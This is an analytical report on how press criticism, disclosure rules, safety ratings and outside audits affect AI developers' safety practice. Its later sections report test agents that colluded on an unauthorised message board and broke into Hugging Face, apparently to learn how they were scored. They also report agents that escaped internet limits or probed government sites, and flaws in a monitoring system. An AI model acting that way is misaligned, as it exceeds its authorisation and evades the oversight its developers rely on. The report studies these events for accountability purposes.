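Anthropic's February 2026 change to its Responsible Scaling Policy drew wide coverage too, but criticism did not reverse it. The company gave up its commitment to slow or stop development unilaterally if it could not show that the risks were under control. Eight months later, Calvin still included the change in a list of complaints about Anthropic, reproduced in thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. Amodei answered Calvin at length with a list of decisions that had required sacrifices from the company, such as delaying its Mythos model and supporting SB 53, California's AI safety law. Google's decision to drop its pledge on weapons and surveillance is a similar case, since shareholders were still contesting its military work more than a year later.

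Anthropic has since moved in the direction its critics wanted, though it has not restored the pledge. In the November essay, Amodei announced that the company had postponed the first stage of training its next model from November to January to improve its security and alignment. He ruled out a safety incident as the reason, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026). But managers can accept a delay they choose more easily than a pledge, because they can end the delay when a competitor gets ahead, while a pledge might force them to stop at the worst possible moment for the business.

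### What quick concessions have in common

A company may give way fastest to a demand that is specific, easy to meet and verify, and based on a conflict between what the company does and what it says about itself. The table gives a rough judgement of each demand.

| Demand | Specific | Cheap | Easy to verify | Conflict with self-image | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free OpenAI's former staff to speak | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Mostly met in six days |
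| Tell Fable 5 users about downgrading | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Promised in one day |
| Stop downgrading Fable 5 requests | Yes | No | Partly | Little | Refused |
| Protect state powers in the draft bill | Partly | Partly | Yes, once the text is public | Yes | Narrow promise in three days, broader principle in about six weeks |
| Make dangerous models easier to block | Partly | No | Yes, once the text is public | Yes | Demanding test defended in October, broader power accepted in principle in November |
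| Restore Anthropic's pledge to slow or stop | Yes | No | Partly | Yes | Not met after eight months |

The two fastest concessions match every part of the prediction. How much a company would have to give up by conceding seems to matter most. Anthropic did not restore its pledge to stop, even though few things could conflict more with its self-image and reputation for caution than dropping it. The demand to restore the pledge was also specific, and anyone could have checked whether it was back in the policy.

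The Fable 5 case gives the clearest comparison, because the two demands concerned the same safeguard and came in the same week. Anthropic agreed to add a notice, which was easy to do, and refused to give competitors unrestricted help. But it also believed that the restriction protected national security, so ease may not fully explain why it accepted one demand and refused the other.

Six demands are too few to separate the effects of the four features, and demands that are easy to meet also tend to be easy to verify. Knowing that the company granted a demand can also make it seem easier to meet. A better test would have people rate each demand before they knew the company's response.

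The November principles may be less of an exception than they appear. Laws based on them would be expensive for Anthropic, but publishing a principle costs much less than following it. Amodei wants the law to require developers to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve the next one, while Anthropic plans to try a 14-day wait on its own. A less cynical explanation for the difference is that a law would hold back competitors too.

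### What practitioners told interviewers

Companies leave few public records of their internal decisions, so interviews with staff are useful evidence of what influences managers. For *Strategies for Increasing Corporate Responsible AI Prioritization*, Wang, Datta and Dickerson (2024) interviewed 16 people from 13 companies between July and September 2023. They asked what had led the companies to put more effort into responsible AI, by which they meant mainly fairness, ethics and bias. All 16 named fear of bad press as a major reason.

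Much of that fear came from what had happened to other companies. Six interviewees said a list of other companies' public failures helped them persuade their own managers. One called such failures the most effective argument. A newspaper story about one developer may therefore change practice at another that has had no press coverage, and counting reversals only at the criticised companies would miss this effect.

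Another interviewee worried about publicity because it attracts lawsuits. Even a weak case can get far enough that a company has to hand over internal documents, which may be embarrassing.

Fear of the press can also make companies secretive. An interviewee at a social media company said the company was doing responsible-AI work but was too scared to publicise it, in case journalists found fault with it. Managers who saw critics use Anthropic's system card against it could also conclude that disclosure invites criticism. Praise had much less effect than criticism, although one organisation felt it had to live up to a public award for ethics.

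Public attention to generative AI made more people aware of the risks, but according to one interviewee it gave even more momentum to building products.

In *Going public*, Groves, Peppin and colleagues (2023) studied a more ambitious change, involving the public in AI development. Between September 2022 and January 2023, they interviewed nine people who worked at commercial AI labs and three outside experts. They found that labs involved the public only piecemeal, with little lasting effect on the companies. Public participation was expensive, labs had no incentive to be open about it, and the people who took part gained no power over decisions. These findings give no sign that fear of bad press gets members of the public a say in what a company builds, though it may be enough to get a bias test approved.

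Both studies used small samples and recruited partly through the researchers' own networks, so they probably reached people who already cared about the subject. Wang and colleagues also asked specifically about past successes. Most of their interviewees worked in industries such as finance, entertainment and health care, not at companies that train the most capable models. All the interviews took place before OpenAI and Anthropic were anywhere near their present size, and executives with hundreds of billions of dollars committed to computing may weigh bad press differently.

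### How good is the record of public criticism?

In late 2026 Wiblin argued that publicly holding AI companies to account had a "pretty remarkable" record for the modest effort people had put into it. He thinks this pressure works because many people inside the companies want to do the right thing and managers fear that staff will come to see them as the bad guys. He wants more investigative journalism, expert criticism and open objections from employees, partly because dangerous decisions may come too fast for legislation to stop them.

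The Fable 5 reversal supports him best, since it took about a day of online complaints. The OpenAI case also supports him if we count only the work of one reporter and a few commentators as effort. But Kokotajlo had put most of his family's wealth at risk by refusing to sign, and whoever supplied the documents took a risk too. In the dispute over the draft bill, lawyers at specialist organisations could analyse the text over a weekend because donors had already paid for their expertise.

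Insiders may also become less willing to talk to the press. Wiblin cites a Wall Street Journal report suggesting that OpenAI's recent dismissal of three safety researchers grew out of a leak investigation. If employees conclude that talking to reporters will end their careers, critics will have fewer facts to publish.

The record also depends on how one counts failures. Calvin lists nine things that Anthropic did or said, and thezvi's account of the list mentions the withdrawal of only one, a letter to Congress that blamed hacking by Claude on a faulty test set-up. A second item, the draft bill, is under revision. This record is much worse than the famous reversals suggest, but Calvin was listing reasons for concern, so he had little reason to include problems that the company had fixed. Four of his items also concern Anthropic's basic business, such as designing chips and buying computing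 power, which bad press was unlikely to stop.

To count fairly how often public criticism changes developers' safety practice, a researcher would start with every criticism that major newspapers reported in a given year, record what the critics asked for, and check twelve months later whether they got it. King did something similar for boycotts, but nobody seems to have done it for AI developers.

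Such a count would also have to give some demands more weight than others. Critics have so far won a notice telling users which model has answered them, but not a law allowing officials to halt a dangerous training run. Without weights, winning either would count as one success, although the law could matter far more.

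## Disclosure demands, transparency scores and safety grades

Critics of AI developers often ask for information first, partly because managers can easily provide it. But publishing a fact changes a company's behaviour only if someone reads it, can compare it with something, and can penalise the company for a bad result. Suppose a developer reports that its chatbot gives dangerous answers to 4% of users in distress. A hospital choosing a chatbot can use that figure if a competitor reports 1% on the same test. If the competitor reports nothing, or runs an easier test, the hospital can't tell which product is safer, and the developer may lose the contract because it published its figure.

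### Evidence from mines, workplaces and ratings

Some of the best evidence that disclosure changes conduct comes from American mines. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, a financial reform law, required companies registered with the SEC to include their mines' safety records in their financial reports. The government already published those records, so any effect had to come from putting them where investors would see them. Christensen, Liu and colleagues (2016) compared these companies' mines with mines whose owners were not registered with the SEC.

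Safety citations per inspection hour fell by about 11% at the registered companies' mines relative to the others, and injuries fell by 13%, according to Woody in *Academics Assess Benefits of Disclosure as Tool for Social Change*. Productivity fell too, which suggests that managers changed how people worked and not only how they kept records. The comparison assumes that nothing else, such as stricter inspections of large companies, affected the two groups of mines differently at the time. *Can Securities Regulation Solve Social Problems?*, an earlier version of the research, found that a company's market value dropped by an average of 0.39% when it disclosed that inspectors had found an imminent danger at one of its mines.

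Publicity about one company can also change others. In 2009 the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which regulates American workplaces, began sending local media and trade publications press releases about violations that led to fines of at least $40,000, according to Safety+Health's *‘Regulation by Shaming’*. Whether a fine falls just above or just below the $40,000 threshold is largely a matter of chance. *Regulation by Shaming* (Johnson, 2020) used this to separate the effect of the publicity from the effect of the violation. After a release about one facility, other facilities complied better and had fewer injuries. OSHA would have needed 210 extra inspections to achieve the same effect as one release.

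Johnson's evidence suggests that employers improved to avoid costly responses from their workers, who could read about the violations in the local news. The American Economic Association notes that weaker unions and the decline of local newspapers might therefore reduce the effect.

Ratings by private organisations can work as well. Chatterji and Toffel (2010), in *How Firms Respond to Being Rated*, studied several hundred companies whose environmental performance a rating agency had graded for investors. The agency had expanded its coverage, so some companies received their first grade for reasons unrelated to any change in their conduct. Those with poor grades went on to improve more than other companies did, especially where improvement was cheap or likely to pay. In Britain, listed companies cut their greenhouse gas emissions by about 8% relative to European peers after the government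 made them report emissions, according to a study cited in Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Unmitigated?*

All these cases involved something countable, such as injuries, violations or tonnes of gas. Government inspectors produced the records on mines and workplaces. AI developers write most of their own disclosures and choose many of the tests they report, so readers have less to compare and less reason to trust what they read.

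### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

Since 2023, a group of academics has tried to make AI developers' disclosures comparable through an index of foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which companies build products. The index has 100 yes-or-no indicators, each worth one point, covering how a company built its main model, what the model can do, and how people use it. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) describes the latest edition. Two researchers score each indicator separately, and the company can then dispute the result. The index measures disclosure rather than good conduct, so a company would earn the same point for publishing terrible results from a risk test as for publishing excellent ones.

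| Company | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all companies scored | 37 | 58 | 41 |
| IBM | not scored | 64 | 95 |
| Anthropic | 36 | 51 | 46 |
| Google | 40 | 47 | 41 |
| Amazon | 12 | 41 | 39 |
| OpenAI | 48 | 49 | 35 |
| Meta | 54 | 60 | 31 |
| xAI | not scored | not scored | 14 |

The 2024 edition gives the best sign that the index itself changed what companies publish. For the first edition, the researchers gathered public information on ten companies themselves. The next year they asked companies to write reports, and 14 did. On average, each company disclosed previously unpublished information on about 17 indicators.

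The average score fell by 17 points in 2025, but the editions are hard to compare. The researchers introduced 55 new indicators and left only nine unchanged. They also made some of the old ones stricter, because companies had earned points for uninformative answers, such as that a language model could generate text. The group of companies scored also changed. The researchers contacted 23 companies, and only seven wrote a report. The researchers used public sources to write reports for six others, which scored about half as much on average as those seven, and did not score the remaining ten.

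Some of the decline came from companies disclosing less. Of the nine companies scored in both 2024 and 2025, seven lost points. OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its computing provider in 2024 but did not name a provider in 2025. Meta's technical report on Llama 2 described the behaviours the company prohibited, but Meta published no technical report for its Llama 4 models. Among the six companies scored in every edition, Meta and OpenAI went from the most transparent to the least transparent by 2025.

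The differences between companies fit the idea that disclosure depends on readers who can penalize a company. The four companies that sell mainly to businesses averaged 68 points, against 30 for the seven that sell to both businesses and consumers. Wan and colleagues suggest that business customers ask more questions because they take on some of a model's risks when they build it into a product. The five large developers that belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry safety group, all ranked in the middle. They may want to avoid an embarrassing score but see little to gain from an excellent one.

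Companies also prefer to publish what helps them sell. Twelve of the 13 companies reported tests of their models' capabilities, but only four tested for risks before release and published the results with the model. A strong result on a capability test attracts customers, whereas a poor result on a risk test might help someone sue the company.

In 2025 the researchers gave companies example answers for the first time, and IBM copied the format of nearly all of them. IBM still disclosed facts that most competitors kept secret, such as the $10 million it spent on building its model, so the copying was not dishonest. But a company can sometimes earn a point while telling the public little. If a supplier holds the information, for example, the company may only have to admit that it lacks it and name the supplier. Refusals have become standardised too. Anthropic used the same sentence about competitive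 advantage and intellectual property for 27 of the 100 indicators.

### Grades for safety

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against large-scale risks from AI, grades safety practice as well as openness. For the latest edition of its *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, seven outside experts assessed nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, including risk assessment, present harms and plans for keeping control of very advanced systems. The institute openly aims to put reputational pressure on companies by making them easy to compare. The numbers in the table are on the American grading scale, where an A is worth 4.

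| Company | July 2025 | December 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.64) | C+ | C+ (2.66) |
| OpenAI | C (2.10) | C+ | C (2.28) |
| Google DeepMind | C− (1.76) | C | C (2.01) |
| Meta | D (1.06) | D | D+ (1.32) |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) | F (0.62) | D | D− (0.88) |
| Alibaba Cloud | not graded | D− | D− (0.87) |
| xAI | D (1.23) | D | F (0.65) |
| DeepSeek | F (0.37) | D | F (0.47) |
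| Mistral | not graded | not graded | F (0.33) |

In the first edition of the Future of Life Institute's safety index, in 2024, Anthropic received a C, Meta failed, and four other companies got a D+ or lower, according to an IEEE Spectrum article quoted in the forum post *AI Company Safety Assessment Report 2024*. The top grades have since risen slowly. The seven companies graded in both summer 2025 and summer 2026 averaged 1.40 the first time, based on the scores in the institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), and 1.47 the second. This increase in the average may not reflect better practice, because the institute changed the indicators between editions.

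Bad publicity about safety grades may have changed Meta's practice. In December 2025, *It's 'kind of jarring'* (Kulp, 2025) reported in Fortune that Meta, DeepSeek and xAI had some of the worst grades possible. By the following July, Meta had climbed from sixth place to fourth, and the Future of Life Institute credits it with a more detailed safety framework. But the institute also notes that Meta and four other developers published or updated their frameworks as American and European legal deadlines approached, which could explain the change equally well. xAI had the same bad publicity and then fell to seventh place.

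Max Tegmark, who chairs the institute, told a reporter that the index was already influencing discussions inside the companies. As evidence, he said that almost none of them had shown interest in the institute's survey at first, but five of the nine now answered it. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* names the four that did not: Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral. These four ranked lowest in the index. Perhaps careless companies ignore surveys, or perhaps companies that don't respond get no credit for safeguards that outsiders can't see. Either way, answering a survey counts only as attention, the lowest rung of the ladder.

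The grades depend heavily on who gives them. Several reviewers are prominent in warning about advanced AI, and one founded Encode, the advocacy group whose general counsel criticised Anthropic's draft bill. Mistral complained that the index penalises companies that publish their models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, since those companies' customers can add their own safety controls. Reviewers decide for themselves how much each indicator counts, and the institute keeps their individual grades confidential, so an outsider often can't tell whether a company's grade moved because the company changed or because a reviewer counted an indicator more heavily.

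A ranking also puts little pressure on the top-ranked company. The reviewers criticised Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta for weakening their pledges to pause development, but Anthropic kept its C+, and customers comparing the companies would still have found it in first place.

The institute gives each company a list of ways to raise its score "with relatively modest effort". Publishing a whistleblower policy, which it recommends to several Chinese companies, does take modest effort, but restoring the pause pledge, its first recommendation to Anthropic, would take more. A company that wants a better grade will probably publish a whistleblower policy first, since it can do so without changing how managers treat people who speak up.

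Safety frameworks get lower marks from researchers who compare them with practice in older industries. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) graded 12 frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from fields such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. Stelling and colleagues accept that low scores may be natural in such a young field, but a company that adopted its peers' best existing practice on every criterion would score 54%.

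Much of the problem was vague wording, such as companies writing that they "may consider" a pause or would act "as appropriate", which makes it nearly impossible to show that they broke a promise. Stelling and colleagues graded only the text of the frameworks, not what engineers do, so a company could raise its score just by writing firmer commitments. Those would still help, because outsiders could then show when the company had broken them.

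Promises to a government had a similar weakness. In 2023 the White House obtained eight voluntary commitments from leading AI companies, and 16 companies had signed by July 2024. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) divided the commitments into 30 indicators and looked for evidence of each in what the companies had published by the end of 2024. On average, they found evidence for 53% of the indicators, ranging from 83% for OpenAI to 13% for Apple. The average for protecting model weights from theft was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero.

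A zero means the researchers found no public evidence that the company kept its commitment. The company may still have kept it, since only one of the eight commitments was about reporting to the public. The White House set up no way to monitor any of them. The transparency index later provided some of the missing evidence. Eight of the 13 companies in its 2025 edition described how they protect their model weights, some for the first time because its researchers asked.

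### What companies tell investors

Companies listed in the United States must disclose important risks to investors and can be held legally liable for misleading them. In *Whose Risks Count?*, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) tested whether these disclosures cover the harm that AI systems later cause. They collected 9,001 incidents from public databases and 18,229 filings by 328 companies, then used language models, with human checks, to sort both into 24 types of risk. For 1,901 of the incidents, a company involved had made filings both before and after the incident.

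In half of those cases, the companies did not disclose the relevant type of risk before the incident or in the next filing. They disclosed it both times in 44.5% of cases and only afterwards in 5.2%. In November 2024, for example, Google's Gemini chatbot told a student to die, and Alphabet had already warned investors about that type of risk. The same month, changes to Google's search engine cut traffic to independent Turkish news sites by 60 to 80%, and Alphabet did not warn of that type of risk in its filings before or after.

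Companies disclosed the relevant type of risk for 67% of system failures, in which an AI system made errors, broke down or came under attack. They did so for only 2% of social system harms, such as disinformation, surveillance and damage to the supply of reliable news. Large companies can appear to anticipate more harm because they list more risks, so the researchers compared the results with chance by shuffling the risk types among each company's incidents. Companies had warned in advance of 1% of the social harms, compared with the 29% expected by chance.

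The legal test for disclosure explains much of this gap. American law requires companies to disclose material risks, meaning those a reasonable investor would consider important. Defenders of this test, called financial materiality, argue that serious harm to other people eventually costs the company money through fines, lawsuits or lost sales. Under impact materiality, a company would also have to disclose serious effects on people and society that never cost it anything. Requiring both is called double materiality.

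Suppose a company with annual revenue of $300 billion changes its search engine, and 40 small newspapers lose $1 million each. The company would pay nothing if the newspapers had no legal claim, and $40 million, or about 0.01% of its revenue, if they sued and recovered every dollar. Some of the newspapers might close, but an investor could reasonably ignore the matter either way.

Allmendinger and colleagues found a pattern that partly fits this account. Tesla, which can face recalls and lawsuits after a crash, had warned about the relevant type of risk before 93% of its incidents. Amazon had done so for only 8 of 150, possibly because injuries to a few warehouse workers have too little effect on such a large company to matter to its investors. People who suffer discrimination or a breach of privacy can often complain or sue, and companies disclosed those risks more often than social harms,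 though still in fewer than half of cases. The researchers had only the filings, so they cannot tell whether a harm cost the company nothing or the company hid the cost.

Disclosure has grown quickly. The share of incidents involving a type of risk that companies never disclosed fell from 68% in 2022 to 26% in the first half of 2026. For incidents in which AI systems demeaned or misrepresented groups of people, the share fell from 85% before 2024 to 3% since. But for social system harms, it was still 96%. The researchers cannot say how much of the general improvement came from new regulation and how much from the attention that followed ChatGPT's release.

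More warnings have not made the filings much more informative. When an incident involved a risk that a company had already disclosed, the company left the passage unchanged in 45% of cases and made only general changes in another 44%. About 1% of all 1,901 incidents led to a revision that named the technology, product or harm involved. Investors therefore rarely learn from the filings that something has gone wrong. Meta, for instance, added AI agents to its list of risks without saying that the risk had already materialised.

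If anything, these figures overstate the companies' disclosure, because a vague sentence about AI errors counted as a warning about a particular kind. They also leave out companies that were not yet filing, including OpenAI, which was linked to more incidents than any listed company except Alphabet. Anthropic and SpaceX have since gone public, so their warnings will be open to the same comparison.

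Evidence from beyond American filings is much the same. Saeri and colleagues searched annual reports, websites and policies from 200 of the world's largest listed companies in early 2026. Of the top 100, 32% acknowledged no AI risk. Among companies that develop general-purpose AI, 85% acknowledged discrimination but only 15% acknowledged misalignment, the danger that a system pursues aims its developers did not intend. Almost no company in the sample acknowledged the risks that experts had judged most severe, including a race to deploy AI at the expense of safety. These disclosures don't show whether a company manages a risk, since it can do so without mentioning it or mention it without acting.

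The companies that did act after an incident had usually come under other pressure. Allmendinger and colleagues give the example of Meta, which shut down Facebook's face recognition eight months after a court approved a $650 million privacy settlement. They conclude that public authorities could make more harms material by fining companies for them. Investors would then have their own reasons to want to know about those harms.

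### Missing system cards

System cards come closer than filings to what safety campaigners want, because they report tests of a particular model. Until 2026 no American law required them, and developers sometimes published them late. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March 2025 without one, calling the release experimental, and published a short card about three weeks later. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 that April with no system card, saying it was not a frontier model. xAI launched Grok 4 in July and did not publish a card until the following month.

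In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google in an open letter of breaking commitments it had made at an AI summit in Seoul the year before. They wanted it to treat a model as deployed once the public could use it, and to publish its safety evaluations on a fixed timetable. Google replied that it was keeping its commitments. The dispute was about what counted as a release, which the voluntary pledge had left the company room to decide. The signatories could embarrass Google but, as individual members of Parliament, could not penalise it.

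### Laws that compel disclosure

California's SB 53, in force since January 1, 2026, makes part of this compulsory. Developers of the most powerful models must publish a report when they deploy a new one. Large developers must also publish a safety framework and explain any major change to it within 30 days, and they must not make materially false statements about whether they follow it. They can redact trade secrets and details that would endanger security. Stelling and colleagues found that some companies had quietly weakened their frameworks, and the duty to explain changes should make that harder.

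A violation can cost a developer up to $1 million, although Stelling and colleagues point out that it is unclear what counts as violating one's own framework. The fine is so much smaller than the $500 million launch delay in the earlier example that a company that cared only about the fine would pay it to avoid the delay. The law probably has more effect by giving the state's attorney general grounds to investigate, and by making a broken promise a possible offence that journalists and investors will notice.

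New York passed a similar law, the RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027. It requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and to report serious incidents to the state within 72 hours. Anthropic's leaked draft bill would have overridden such laws.

The European Union's AI Act has applied to general-purpose models since August 2025, with penalties from August 2026. Much of the information it requires goes to regulators. Companies that sign its Code of Practice send their safety frameworks to the EU's AI Office, which does not have to publish them. The main public requirement is a summary of each model's training data, the subject on which companies had scored worst in the transparency index. Wan and colleagues expected this requirement to raise scores from 2026. They also noticed that Google had added harmful manipulation, a risk the Code names, to its safety framework,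 so the rules may already have changed what companies write.

Disclosure can become less informative once it is compulsory. In 2011 the SEC issued guidance on cybersecurity risks. According to research that Allmendinger and colleagues cite, companies then began to list those risks whether or not they were particularly exposed, and the link between a company's warnings and its later breaches weakened. System cards could also become less informative if developers' lawyers settle on wording that is safe to repeat for every model. Unless an outsider tests the model or examines the company's records, readers will have trouble telling a careful report from a copied one.

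## Outside audits and incident investigations

An outside auditor can publish results that a developer would have kept to itself. The best evidence that publishing them changes products comes from face analysis software, where researchers could compare companies an audit had named with companies it had left out.

### Gender Shades and its follow-up

Joy Buolamwini started the Gender Shades project in 2016 for her master's thesis at MIT, after her own struggles with face detection systems, according to the Algorithmic Justice League's *Celebrating 5 Years of Gender Shades*. She and Timnit Gebru tested programs that guess a person's gender from a photograph, sold by IBM, Microsoft and the Chinese company Megvii, which calls its software Face++. Some widely used sets of test photographs showed mostly lighter-skinned people, up to almost 95%, so Buolamwini and Gebru assembled a new set in which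 46.4% of the faces had darker skin.

They ran the test in May 2017. In December they sent their paper to the three companies with the company names removed, and in February 2018 they published the names. Raji and Buolamwini (2019) repeated the test in August 2018 for *Actionable Auditing*, adding Amazon and Kairos. The table gives the gap, in percentage points, between each program's error rates for darker-skinned women and for the group it classified best.

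| Company | In the first audit? | May 2017 | August 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | Yes | 34.4 | 16.7 |
| Face++ | Yes | 33.7 | 3.6 |
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8 | 1.5 |
| Amazon | No | not tested | 31.4 |
| Kairos | No | not tested | 22.5 |

Each program misclassified at most about 1% of its best group, so each gap is close to the program's error rate for darker-skinned women. Biometric Update's *New facial biometric bias study from Buolamwini fans flames of controversy* reports that IBM's program classified only 65.3% of these women correctly in the first audit. Its error rate for them fell from 34.7% to 17.0%.

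The evidence that Gender Shades led companies to change their products is unusually strong by the three tests of cause. All three named companies released new versions after they received the results, IBM in 66 days and the others in just over six months. In 2018, the two unnamed companies had accuracy gaps like those of the named companies in 2017. IBM and Microsoft also mentioned the paper when they announced their new versions, although companies have reason to credit their critics.

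The comparison is incomplete because nobody tested Amazon or Kairos in 2017, so both might have improved from an even worse start. Raji and Buolamwini also did not pick the two companies at random. They chose Amazon because police were using its software, and a company that sells to police may care less about such criticism than one that sells to software developers.

The improvement covers only one task. In 2019 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology tested 189 programs, most of them built to check whether two photographs show the same person. Depending on the program, false matches were 10 to 100 times as common for Asian and African American faces as for white ones. A company can also choose a favorable measure. IBM rebuilt the Gender Shades test and reported an error rate of 3.46% for darker-skinned women, but it counted only the answers its program gave with at least 99%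 confidence.

In June 2020, after protests for racial equality across the United States, IBM stopped selling face recognition altogether. Amazon stopped selling it to police for at least a year, and Microsoft did the same pending a federal law on the subject. The audit probably contributed, since campaigners and a group of Amazon shareholders had cited it in their letters, but the companies acted two years after it and during a national movement. They were also responding to a different complaint, an objection to police surveillance itself, which making the software equally accurate for everyone would not resolve.

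The original demand required little sacrifice from the named companies because fixing the errors also improved their products. Their overall error rates fell by 5.7 to 8.3 percentage points. But to meet the demand, IBM built a new training set from Flickr photographs of people who had never agreed to this use.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

Buolamwini and Gebru used the programs as any software developer could, so they didn't need permission. Outsiders can't test a model this way while its developer is still training it or using it only internally, and that is when the most serious known incident happened.

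In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI had meant to keep about 1,200 agents isolated from one another. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unauthorised message board, and about 700 joined the attack, according to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*. The agents were apparently trying to find out how the test scored them.

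On July 28 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced models, described what outside investigators would need after an incident like the one involving Hugging Face. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR said they should be able to run the models involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour.

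OpenAI then let Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR investigate on site, along with Ryan Greenblatt, the chief scientist of Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes what they found. Their first visit lasted two days, and OpenAI invited them back twice, for six days in all, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). They took no payment, according to noze.

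Six days was too short for three people to read the material themselves, so they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they acknowledged had much worse judgement than human researchers. Greenblatt later wrote that the agents' reports often left out key details or were wrong.

The report came out on August 26, the same day as OpenAI's own (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). Wijk and colleagues stated that OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions, apart from the redactions they pointed out. On the forum LessWrong, a commenter on the *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* blamed OpenAI for setting very restrictive terms and then taking credit for an independent investigation. The commenter wanted investigators to have the access that the National Transportation Safety Board has after an air crash,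 by law if necessary.

By the time the report appeared, OpenAI had paused some work, adopted new safety practices and started to rewrite its Preparedness Framework. The case for crediting outsiders is stronger for some other repairs. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that METR and Redwood each sent one researcher to review OpenAI's system for monitoring its agents between July 21 and August 11. It adds that OpenAI says it has patched the flaws they found in its production safeguards, but that they have not verified this. If the repairs work, the review changed daily practice, the fourth rung of the ladder.

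The public learned little from the review. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while everyone else got a broad summary in October. OpenAI could redact the summary, and the reviewers had agreed not to reveal anything it removed.

### Why OpenAI paused

OpenAI announced the August pause on the 18th, eight days before the outside report. For two weeks it suspended training meant to prepare its latest models for release, and it kept its largest planned training run on hold until August 28, according to its post *Path to Astra*. In late September it stopped further training of its most capable models. It also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests, Reuters reported.

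The break-in came before all of these decisions, as did a separate warning about Astra, a newer model that had played no part in the break-in. OpenAI could not rule out that Astra had crossed the "critical" threshold for cybersecurity risk in the Preparedness Framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*. Altman said the company paused because it had always promised to act if its models' capabilities outran its safety work. That explanation flatters OpenAI, so it deserves little weight on its own. But most of the framework dates from 2023, so the company probably did not invent the threshold to justify a pause it wanted for other reasons.

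The outside investigators may have told OpenAI what they were finding before they published, and the review of its monitoring system ended a week before the announcement. No public record shows that either influenced the decision. OpenAI restarted its largest run two days after the investigators published, so publication did not prolong the pause.

Official inquiries fit the dates badly too, because the Senate's began only in September, although another may already have been under way in private.

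Staff are a more plausible influence. Several senior people responsible for safety at OpenAI had recently left, including Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, told Axios that more researchers would have left if there had been no pause. His explanation fits the timing, but he does not work at OpenAI, and no internal document confirms it.

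Anthropic also held work back after its own models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during tests. In mid-August it said that its safeguards made a pause unnecessary, but at the end of the month it disclosed that it had suspended some of its riskier training for several weeks. Axios reports that every major developer had cyber incidents around that time, so there is no unaffected company to use as a comparison.

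According to two news agencies, the more immediate cause of the September pause was the behaviour of OpenAI's own models, but they cited different incidents. Press Trust of India, drawing on OpenAI's report, traced the pause to September 20, when an agent in training got around limits on its internet access. The Associated Press linked it to agents that had probed US government websites during the summer.

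Outsiders therefore probably deserve little credit for the decisions to stop, but they may deserve more for the publicity around those decisions. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on July 16, four days before OpenAI concluded that its own agents were likely responsible, so OpenAI could not have kept the attack secret. Altman had also publicly endorsed a slower pace eight days before the September escape. If OpenAI had carried on as usual after the escape, it would have had to explain a broken promise as well as another incident.

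### The promise to let evaluators in

Altman was answering *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay Dario Amodei published on September 12. Amodei cited the Hugging Face incident and proposed three steps, the first of which Anthropic would take on its own. It would give outside evaluators the same access as its employees so they could examine models during training, report incidents and check whether the company followed its safety practices (Outlook India, *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*). The access would be permanent (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*). Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same.

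Until recently, evaluators often tested only the finished model, shortly before its release. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. It adds that much of the risk depends on a company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every use of a model. A model may also behave differently when it can tell that it is being tested.

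Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR on October 15. METR is the only evaluator in the highest of three tiers. In the lowest tier, groups such as SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, do narrow reviews and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Middle-tier evaluators receive more information and can publish without approval, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026).

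OpenAI followed on November 16 with agreements covering four organisations. One of them, Apollo, has published some of the most detailed terms. Each arrangement in the table involves six evaluators.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Permanent, according to the September pledge | Four months |
| Material | Tools broadly comparable to those of Anthropic's own risk teams | Models, code and records relevant to four agreed claims |
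| Staff | Employees may share information as they would with a colleague | Employees whom OpenAI has approved; Apollo can suggest others |
| Exclusions | Customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture | Anything OpenAI withholds for technical, security or intellectual property reasons |
| Publication | No veto, but Anthropic can require redactions in narrow categories | OpenAI can request redactions of confidential material, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |
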